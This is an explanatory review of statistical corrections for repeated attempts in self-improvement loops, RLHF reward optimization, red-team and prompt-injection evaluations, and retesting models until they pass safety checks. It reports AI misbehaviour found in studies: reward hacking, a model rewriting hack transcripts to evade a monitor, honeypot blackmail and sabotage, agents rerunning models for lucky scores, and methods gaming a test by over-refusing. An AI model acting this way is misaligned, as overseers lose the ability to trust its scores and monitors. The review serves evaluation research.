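ZayxShawn's PACE tests each change with an e-value. It runs the current and new versions on the same questions and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. It starts with one imaginary dollar and bets half its current total on the new version at each remaining question. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the change if the total reaches 20 dollars, which takes at least eight wins, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

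As in the coin example, this keeps the chance of accepting a useless change at or below 5%. But the limit applies to each change separately, not to the whole run, and the proof doesn't cover adaptive reuse of the questions.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so the loop could make a large gain by removing it. The experiment used a 40-question test and five runs with each of two small models. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate questions. PACE made only the one useful change. In another experiment, the models' answers were partly random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost no changes, and accuracy stayed at its starting level.

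Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, aim for a stronger guarantee. With their method, REUSE, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the whole run is a real improvement. The proposing model learns only which change won each round, if any, and never sees a test score. As with the Ladder, this leaves a limited number of feedback histories to correct for. If p of the first t − 1 rounds led to an acceptance and each round had K proposals, there are

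C(t − 1, p) × K^p

possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. REUSE divides its 5% error budget among all these histories, all the rounds and all the proposals in each round. With eight proposals per round, there are about 80 million possible histories by round 100 if the loop has accepted three changes. Even so, the improvement needed to pass grows slowly. With 10,000 questions and versions that differ on 10% of them, a change has to be worth about 1.2 points to pass reliably in the first round, and about 2.7 points in round 100.

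Sun and colleagues compared several rules in a loop that improved a program for classifying forest types. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The table gives the average true gain in percentage points and the total number of false acceptances in 30 runs.

| Rule | Gain, 2,000 test examples | False acceptances | Gain, 10,000 test examples | False acceptances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
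| Greedy | 7.04 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| 5% test for each change | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

The 5% test stands in for PACE but uses a fixed number of examples. The Bonferroni rule also had no false acceptances, although it doesn't allow for feedback from earlier rounds. The experiment therefore shows that REUSE could allow for this feedback without losing accuracy, but not that doing so was necessary.

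### Why the conclusions differ

The three papers differ mainly over the purpose of an acceptance rule. ZayxShawn emphasises false acceptances, as do Sun and colleagues, while Hu and Tang judge the rules by the final system's accuracy. REUSE eliminated false acceptances in its experiment but did not produce a better classifier than greedy acceptance. PACE matched greedy acceptance on one of the two models with a planted flaw and did better on the other, but ZayxShawn regards that difference as within the noise of five runs. A loop can accept many useless changes and still produce a good system if it also finds the useful ones.

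The size of the test matters too. Hu and Tang's smallest loops had 16 questions, while Sun and colleagues used at least 2,000 examples. If REUSE allotted half its error budget to the acceptance test, a first-round change in a 16-question loop would have to fix at least 10 of the current version's mistakes to pass, and few real improvements are that large.

The findings conflict more directly on whether greedy acceptance reduces accuracy. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs, but not in the preregistered ones. ZayxShawn's random answers may have weakened lock-in, because a version that answers afresh each round doesn't keep a score it got by luck.

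If only the final system matters, greedy acceptance followed by a check on new questions seems adequate in these experiments. A strict rule is more valuable when each accepted change has to be trustworthy, but it requires a large test set.

### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

Many qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, can't be checked against an answer key, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model's score, called the reward, is a proxy for what people want. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to make high-reward answers more likely.

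Best-of-n has an obvious number of attempts, but reinforcement learning changes the probability of every possible answer at once. A common substitute for a count is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model π has moved from the starting model π₀:

KL = average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the new model

To see how this relates to best-of-n, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting model's answers with a lower reward. If no two answers tie, the starting model's ranks are spread evenly, with density 1. The best of n has rank at most u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is then

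∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ × ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 for the best of four answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. It equals the natural logarithm of the number of attempts minus a term close to 1. The same logarithm determines how much data a Bonferroni-style guarantee needs.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper limit. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the most best-of-n can do is always choose the better one, so the divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69, for any n. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n attempts.

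Developers can limit this movement by subtracting a KL penalty during training. The training process then maximises the average reward minus β × KL, and the best possible model under this objective has

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward. For one answer to become 100 times more likely relative to another, its reward has to be higher by β × ln 100, or 4.6β. The KL penalty is thus a breadth correction, because it demands a higher score for a larger departure from the starting model. But a fixed β makes no allowance for how reliable the reward model is.

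### What happens when training pushes too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard early measurements of this problem. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on its choices and then optimised language models against the proxies. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

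best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is not the penalty strength. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Luck alone can't explain the fall in true reward, so something else must contribute, such as answers that exploit a systematic flaw in the reward model. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) points of true reward on average. This is the shrinkage factor h² again. Because it is never negative, more selection would not lower the true reward on average, though the gains would be smaller than the proxy indicates.

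In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It reduced how far the model moved, but at any distance the gold score was no better than without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL of 5.9 isn't always equivalent to 1,000 attempts.

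### How far should the model move?

More preference data should justify a wider search, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much wider. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A model with a KL budget of K can then improve its average reward by at most σ√(2K). Having only M human comparisons imposes a similar limit, with K replaced by roughly the logarithm of M. The achievable gain therefore grows in proportion to

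√min(ln M, K)

A KL budget much larger than ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, adds no further gain and risks over-optimisation, while a smaller one doesn't make full use of the data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would roughly double the useful budget but raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a large gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Developers can use the formula to set the KL limit according to the evidence, much as a Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold according to the number of tests. However, a gold model only stands in for people, whose preferences may be harder to learn.

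### Do penalties, ensembles or fresh data help?

Even a well-chosen KL limit can let a model exploit the reward model. If 1% of the starting model's answers use some trick that the reward model overrates, a model that always uses the trick has a KL of ln 100, or about 4.6. That is less than the KL from picking the best of 1,000 answers. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this kind of collapse onto shortcuts already present in the starting model. In its experiments, a very strong penalty discouraged both useful and harmful changes.

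Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without it, including some that scored answers with fixed rules. The paper describes the penalty as a last resort because it limits the damage from a flawed reward model without fixing the flaw. That seems right, and it explains why the penalty matters less when the reward is accurate.

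Moving the reference point can work better than holding it fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaced the starting model in the penalty with the latest version, which worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. Replacing the reference model is a looser correction for search breadth, because it limits how far the model can move in each stage but not in total.

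Reward ensembles raise the standard of evidence by scoring each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early example. An answer that one model overrates by chance is less likely to get a high score from all of them. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from ensembles as partial.

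New preference data are the closest equivalent to new test questions. People can compare answers from the latest model, including any that exploit the old reward model, and developers can train a new reward model on those comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of this process with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation fell from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the problem never disappeared. The most reliable version restarted the language model from its original state each round, which discarded any learned ways of exploiting earlier reward models but also left less room for improvement.

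## Can red-team findings be corrected for the number of attempts?

No single correction for the number of attempts works for all red-team findings, because whether and how that number matters depends on what the report claims. It may claim that a particular input makes the model fail, that the model tends to behave in a certain way, that the testers found nothing, or that one model is safer than another. A wider search turns up more failures, just as a wider search in training turns up more changes that raise a score, but a failure is no less real because it took 100,000 prompts to find.

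### One reproducible failure

A tester who finds a prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions can prove it by running the prompt again. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an existence proof and exempt it from their criticism of red-team statistics. Thousands of earlier failed prompts don't weaken the proof, because the repeat is fresh evidence. The failed prompts do matter for estimating how often the successful one works. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 100% success rate on the run that first revealed it, so the estimate should use only later runs.

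Testers usually have a program or another AI model judge which outputs are failures, because there are too many outputs to read. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs. In 100,000 attempts, there would be about ten real failures. The judge would flag nine of them and 100 harmless outputs, so only about 8% of the flagged outputs would be real failures. If a second judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes checked the flagged outputs, it would flag about eight of the nine real failures and, on average, 0.1 of the 100 harmless outputs.

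AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, had a panel of three judges review every apparent success in its tests of leading models. One part of the tests used fixed attack templates in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. The panel confirmed at most 0.2% of these as successes, or about 100 per model. A single judge that wrongly flagged one output in 1,000 would have added about 50 false successes.

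A panel can't remove mistakes that its members share, and automated judges make many mistakes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight common judges on the same 1,040 outputs from two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled every output by hand and found 48 successful attacks. The table compares four of the judges with those labels.

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other outputs wrongly flagged, out of 992 |
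| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Even six false flags in 992 would mean about 600 false alarms in 100,000 harmless outputs. Some of the errors were also systematic. OpenAI Moderation looks only at the response, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs. Rerunning it would repeat that mistake. Other differences came from disagreement about what counts as harm, such as whether an obviously absurd fake news story could mislead anyone. A different person might have labelled some outputs differently.

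A finding can also be wrong because the prompt was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers a harmless request will do so reliably, so reproducing the result can't reveal this mistake. The best check is for a person to read each flagged request and output, which is feasible when there are 109 instead of 100,000.

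### A tendency to misbehave

A reproducible failure doesn't establish a pattern. The claim that a model tends to behave in some way is statistical, and an automated search over many possible patterns will find striking examples that suggest tendencies the model doesn't have.

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the false discovery rates (FDRs) of five methods that use a language model to look for patterns in another model's behaviour. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another was to find when an image generator favours cats of a certain colour. Some methods adapted their questions to earlier answers, and one asked the model about itself. None used a statistical test. Averaged over the tasks, the methods' FDRs ranged from 0.4 to 0.95, so even for the best method, roughly four in ten reported patterns were false.

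Testing each proposed pattern on new queries and applying e-BH brought the FDR down to around the 10% target, but this was the correction that lost 36% of the true discoveries. Madras and colleagues suspected that part of the loss came from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. If a search allows for up to 30 hypotheses, a single discovery at the 10% level requires an e-value of 300, even if the search ends up testing only ten. A search planned for ten would require an e-value of only 100.

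Their own method, DISCO, sets the threshold according to how many hypotheses the search actually tested:

1. An AI agent proposes a behaviour and expresses its absence as a null hypothesis. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the model exceeds 100 words in at most 20% of its summaries of famous novels.
2. The agent sends the model a batch of relevant prompts, and a statistical test turns the outputs into a p-value.
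3. DISCO converts the p-value into an e-value, κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. It multiplies the hypothesis's running total, which starts at 1, by this e-value.
4. If the total reaches a ceiling, or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of batches, DISCO freezes it and allows no more tests. In the experiments with AI models, the ceiling was 50 and the maximum was three batches.
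5. The agent continues with a new hypothesis or an unfrozen one until the query budget runs out. DISCO then applies e-BH to all the totals.

With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a higher p-value reduces it. Three batches with p = 0.01 would bring the total to 125, which is enough for a discovery among 10 hypotheses but not among 30.

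Using the final count is safe only if chance variation in the outputs can't influence it too much. If the agent stopped proposing hypotheses whenever one happened to look promising, the count would be low, and the threshold lenient, just when a false positive was most likely. DISCO therefore hides the outputs from the part of the agent that picks the next hypothesis. This part receives the wording of earlier hypotheses, the number of batches each has had, and a rough range for each total. Another version shows the agent everything but has a weaker guarantee.

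If the final e-BH step runs at level α, the general guarantee is

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K × P_H

Here E_A is the largest average total that a true null hypothesis can have if it stays below the ceiling, P_H is the chance that a true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and K is the most hypotheses the search could test. DISCO can set α so that the whole expression stays below the target. In the experiments with AI models, Madras and colleagues used a tighter guarantee that holds unless a true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling. They expected this to happen in about 3% of searches.

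The table shows the average number of true discoveries per search and the estimated false discovery rate (FDR). A discovery counted as true if it held up in a significance test on 100 new queries. On text tasks, the investigator agent, which kept a research log and adapted its questions, made the most true discoveries of the five uncorrected methods.

| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
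| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator agent, no correction | 4.01 | 27% | 3.53 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.03 | 2% | 2.38 | 10% |
| Batch-by-batch search, e-BH with a fixed maximum | 4.39 | 1% | 4.11 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.11 | 0% | 6.92 | 1% |

DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the closest alternative with a guarantee. It also beat the uncorrected investigator agent. The correction can't explain that result, because a correction only removes findings. DISCO allocates its queries differently, for example by dropping unpromising hypotheses early, and it uses different prompts for the agent.

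A simpler rule, which declared a discovery whenever a total reached 10, did about as well. It averaged 7.86 true discoveries on text and 5.92 on images, with an estimated FDR of 1% on both. But it has no FDR guarantee, and its FDR exceeded the target in simulations where true patterns were sparse. DISCO's guarantee assumes that earlier queries don't affect the model's answers, and a pattern it finds may hold only for the kind of prompts the agent wrote.

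### Finding nothing

A clean result doesn't show that a model never fails, but it does limit how often the model is likely to fail. If each of n independent attempts causes a failure with probability p, the largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that handles all 520 safely has a failure rate of at most 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence.

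This bound assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a known share, the tester must divide the bound by that share. OpenAI Moderation caught 13 of the 48 successes in the study by Wan and colleagues. At that rate, a clean result on 520 prompts would rule out only failure rates above about 2.1%.

Independence is harder to guarantee. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no such attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Treating each scenario as one trial gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate. The technology news site VentureBeat describes a test of the earlier Opus 4.8 with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. If the Opus 5 test also had ten per scenario, the total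 was 1,290 attempts, and treating them all as independent would lower the bound to 0.23%. But when one attempt fails in a scenario, similar attempts in that scenario will probably fail too.

A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that such a test is worth is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. With ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.1, 1,290 attempts are worth about 679, which gives a bound of 0.44%. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 129, and the bound is 2.3% again.

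It also matters whether a red-team report counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

Attackers who learn as they go reduce the number of independent trials even further. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires a new start, with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. If five such campaigns of thousands of prompts each all failed, the chance that a sixth succeeds could still be as high as about 45%.

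Even one campaign can be strong evidence if it would probably have exposed an unsafe model. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result, meaning the campaign fails, divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the same campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a clean result reduces the odds by only a third. Testers can estimate the 90% figure by attacking a model known to have the flaw. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often the attacks succeed.

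The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Willison (2026) discusses a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. By the rule of three, attempts of the same kind would succeed at most 0.05% of the time if they were independent, but Willison warns that the result offers no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Similarly, a benchmark result bounds the failure rate in ordinary use only if the benchmark's prompts resemble what users send. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

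Kaur still thinks clean results can be valuable. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Even a single failure favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five. But if the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Some failure rates are too low for any practical test to rule out.

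Reports often leave out what readers need to calculate a bound. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a very serious way around the model's safeguards, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Readers need that number, and a description of how the testers made the attempts, to judge how much weight to give the finding.

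### Comparing models after different numbers of attempts

Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, this is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attacker succeeded, not the share of attempts that worked. If the attacker can try each request many times and needs only one success, the rate rises with the number of tries.

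Their main example is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the second generated one. If every response had just a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better.

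Chouldechova and colleagues also tried using no attack method. They gave an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, the same plain requests 50 times each, with its answers set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 specialised methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repeated attempts alone account for much of the apparent success of sophisticated attacks.

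Comparisons between models also depend on the number of attempts, and the single-attempt success rate is not enough to correct for this. Suppose model A always fails on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while model B has an independent 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. The attack success rate after one attempt per request is 20% for both models. After ten attempts, it is still 20% for A but 89% for B.

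Some developers now report attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* summarises the results. The last column shows the success rates expected if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

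| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate with equal, independent chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The reported rate rises much more slowly than the simple formula predicts, probably because some targets are far harder to break than others. Applying the formula to the single-attempt rate would greatly overestimate the risk at 100 attempts, but the 4.7% alone would understate it.

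The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Other developers' reports are harder to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. In August 2026 OpenAI published average success rates for attacks hidden in outside content. These were between 2.94% and 3.77% for three versions of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection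 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because they come from different tests and only the Opus 5 figure is a rate after 15 attempts.

A score reported under one model's name can also depend on other parts of the system. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 for prompt injection as users would encounter it, which means the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer if a safety filter blocks a request. This is a sensible way to measure the risk to users, but the score partly reflects the filter and the older model.

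A shared competition can expose several models to the same attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public one on prompt injection. But if participants can choose their targets, they may give up sooner on a model with a reputation for being hard to attack, so the organisers would still need to report results by the number of attempts on each model.

When models face different numbers of attempts, judge errors also inflate their measured attack success rates by different amounts. Suppose that neither of two models ever fails, but the judge wrongly flags one output in 1,000. If the first model faces ten attempts per target and the second faces 100, attackers will appear to succeed on 1% of targets against the first and 9.5% against the second.

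Giving both models the same number of attempts doesn't solve this if the judge is better at assessing one model than the other. For a single attempt with true success rate a, the expected measured rate is

a × (share of real successes caught) + (1 − a) × (share of other outputs wrongly flagged)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For one model, the judge correctly flags 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of other outputs, so the measured rate is 46%. For the other, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. They recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for every model.

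Wan and colleagues saw judges disagree in this way on real outputs. One type of attack succeeded about equally often against Llama 2 and Llama 3 according to human labels (4.2% and 5.0%). The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%). Only the OpenAI Moderation difference was still significant after Holm's correction, and it came mostly from wrongly flagged refusals.

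Comparing two models fairly also takes far more data than bounding one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power is about 23%, so the test would usually miss this twofold difference.

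## If a model is retried until it passes a safety test, what is the pass worth?

If a model fails a red-team exercise or another safety test, its developer can change it and retest it until it passes. The final pass may mean that the model has become safe, or only that one of many versions got past the test.

Some researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, see retrying a model until it passes a safety test as uncontrolled multiple comparisons. A team might run safety checks on a new system in a sealed simulation, adjust the system when it fails, and repeat the same checks. The failures become milder over many rounds until the system passes. The team has selected for passing those checks, which a system can do by becoming safe or by misbehaving only in ways the checks miss. This selection can happen without anyone intending it,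 just as a researcher can p-hack unintentionally through forking paths.

Others reply that the value of a pass depends on what the team does after a failure. If the team discards the failed model and trains a new one by a different method, a pass on the tenth try is worth as much as a pass on the first. A pass is worth less if the team trains the failed model to pass the test, because a misaligned model can learn to pass while staying misaligned.

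### Discarding the failures

Suppose developers have a long list of training methods, and a method picked at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The safety test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If each new method is an independent random pick, this figure doesn't depend on how many models failed earlier.

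But the chance that the whole process ends with a misaligned model in use does depend on the number of tries. Each try has a 9% chance of producing an aligned model that passes, a 9% chance of producing a misaligned one that passes, and an 82% chance of failing the test. The table assumes that developers deploy the first model that passes.

| Maximum tries | Deploy an aligned model | Deploy a misaligned model | Deploy nothing | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
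| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 22% | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 50% |

This is the difference between the false discovery rate (FDR) and the family-wise error rate (FWER). If the null hypothesis is that a model is misaligned, a misaligned model that passes is a false positive. The share of passes that are false is 50% whatever the number of tries, while the chance of any false positive rises from 9% to 43%. (Strictly, the FDR counts a search with no passes as zero, so over all searches it would also be 43% here. The 50% applies once a model has passed.)

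The 50% is the figure to use when deciding whether to trust a model that has passed, but deciding how many tries to allow requires the other columns. If a misaligned model could do great harm and little would be lost by deploying nothing, allowing ten tries is much worse than allowing one, even though a pass is equally strong evidence in both cases.

A Bonferroni-style correction for ten tries would make the test ten times stricter. If only 1% of misaligned models passed, and aligned ones still passed 90% of the time, the chance of deploying a misaligned model would fall from 43% to 5.9%. A model that passed would then have a 91% chance of being aligned. A stricter test would probably fail more aligned models too, so developers might do better to add a second test. If it had the same error rates as the first, and the two tests' errors were independent, a model that passed both would have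 a 90% chance of being aligned.

### When training methods fail together

The 50% figure is right only if the methods succeed or fail independently. That is unlikely, because the same researchers tend to come up with the methods and apply them to similar models and data. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, in which case half the methods work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. The average success rate is still 10%, but now each failure is evidence that alignment is hard.

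| Try on which a model first passes | Chance it is aligned, independent methods | Chance it is aligned, methods that fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.6% |

In the last column, a pass on the tenth try is worth almost nothing, even though the developers discarded every failure and changed nothing in response. So the warning about multiple comparisons partly applies even when nobody trains on the test, and a developer who reports a pass should also report how many models failed first.

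The success rate may also be far below 10%. If only 1% of models are aligned, a model that passes the same test has an 8% chance of being aligned. With a weaker test, which aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance is 2%. Holding a test back from training preserves whatever value the test has, but doesn't make a weak test more informative.

### Learning from the failures

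Developers usually look at why a model failed and choose the next method accordingly, which is adaptive reuse of the test. Some of what they learn may make models safer, but some may only help misaligned models pass the test.

Suppose that after several rounds, half of misaligned models pass instead of 10%, and the share of aligned models hasn't changed. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 450 misaligned ones now pass, so a model that passes has about a 17% chance of being aligned. To bring this back to 50%, the developers' changes would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to about 36%. Learning from failures can be worthwhile, but only if it improves the models faster than it weakens the test.

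In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test of how much repeated attempts with feedback can weaken a safety check. The company uses an automated monitor to look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. Anthropic had the model rewrite transcripts of known reward hacks to make them harder to detect. After a single rewrite, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe problem. When the model could rewrite each transcript up to 50 times and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra attempts. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train models against this monitor.

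In a larger experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods, apply them to small language models and use the resulting safety scores to plan their next attempts. The agents never saw the test questions. One team tried to reduce prompt injection and received scores from only one test. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on that test. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection test and made the score worse on a third (−11.9%).

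The researchers repeated this with three larger teams, each working on a different test of resistance to jailbreaks. Together the teams scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 24% to 79% of the gap, depending on the test, but almost none of the improvement carried over to other measures of when the model refuses. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything, and in the worst case it answered only 6% of harmless requests. A separate check rejected such methods.

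Searching on several tests at once worked much better. For each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents had to improve scores on three to five tests together, and in all ten cases the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out test. As with an ensemble of reward models, a method that exploits a quirk of one test will probably not score well on the others.

Even then, a higher-ranked method didn't always produce a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited four methods against deception in simulated conversations, using a scale from 1 to 10 on which lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5, and the top method 2.1. Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking, though four methods for each problem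 are too few to show that the top half never matters.

Some agents also reran the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. They did this in 26 of 1,601 attempts, and one of these reruns reached the top three of its ranking.

### Training on the test

Training a model directly on a safety test should weaken the test more than selection does, because training adjusts the model itself towards passing. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) with honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In these, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time.

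The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation, which reduced the rate to 15%. Transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of that data reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the low rate on the honeypots was no longer a good guide to how the model behaved elsewhere.

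The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It had trained on such situations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training toward the same goal with different material: conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. In the honeypots, the AI itself faces the temptation and can act on it. The advice conversations produced the same improvement on the honeypots with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Because the training data didn't imitate the test, the improved score was also better evidence that the model had changed.

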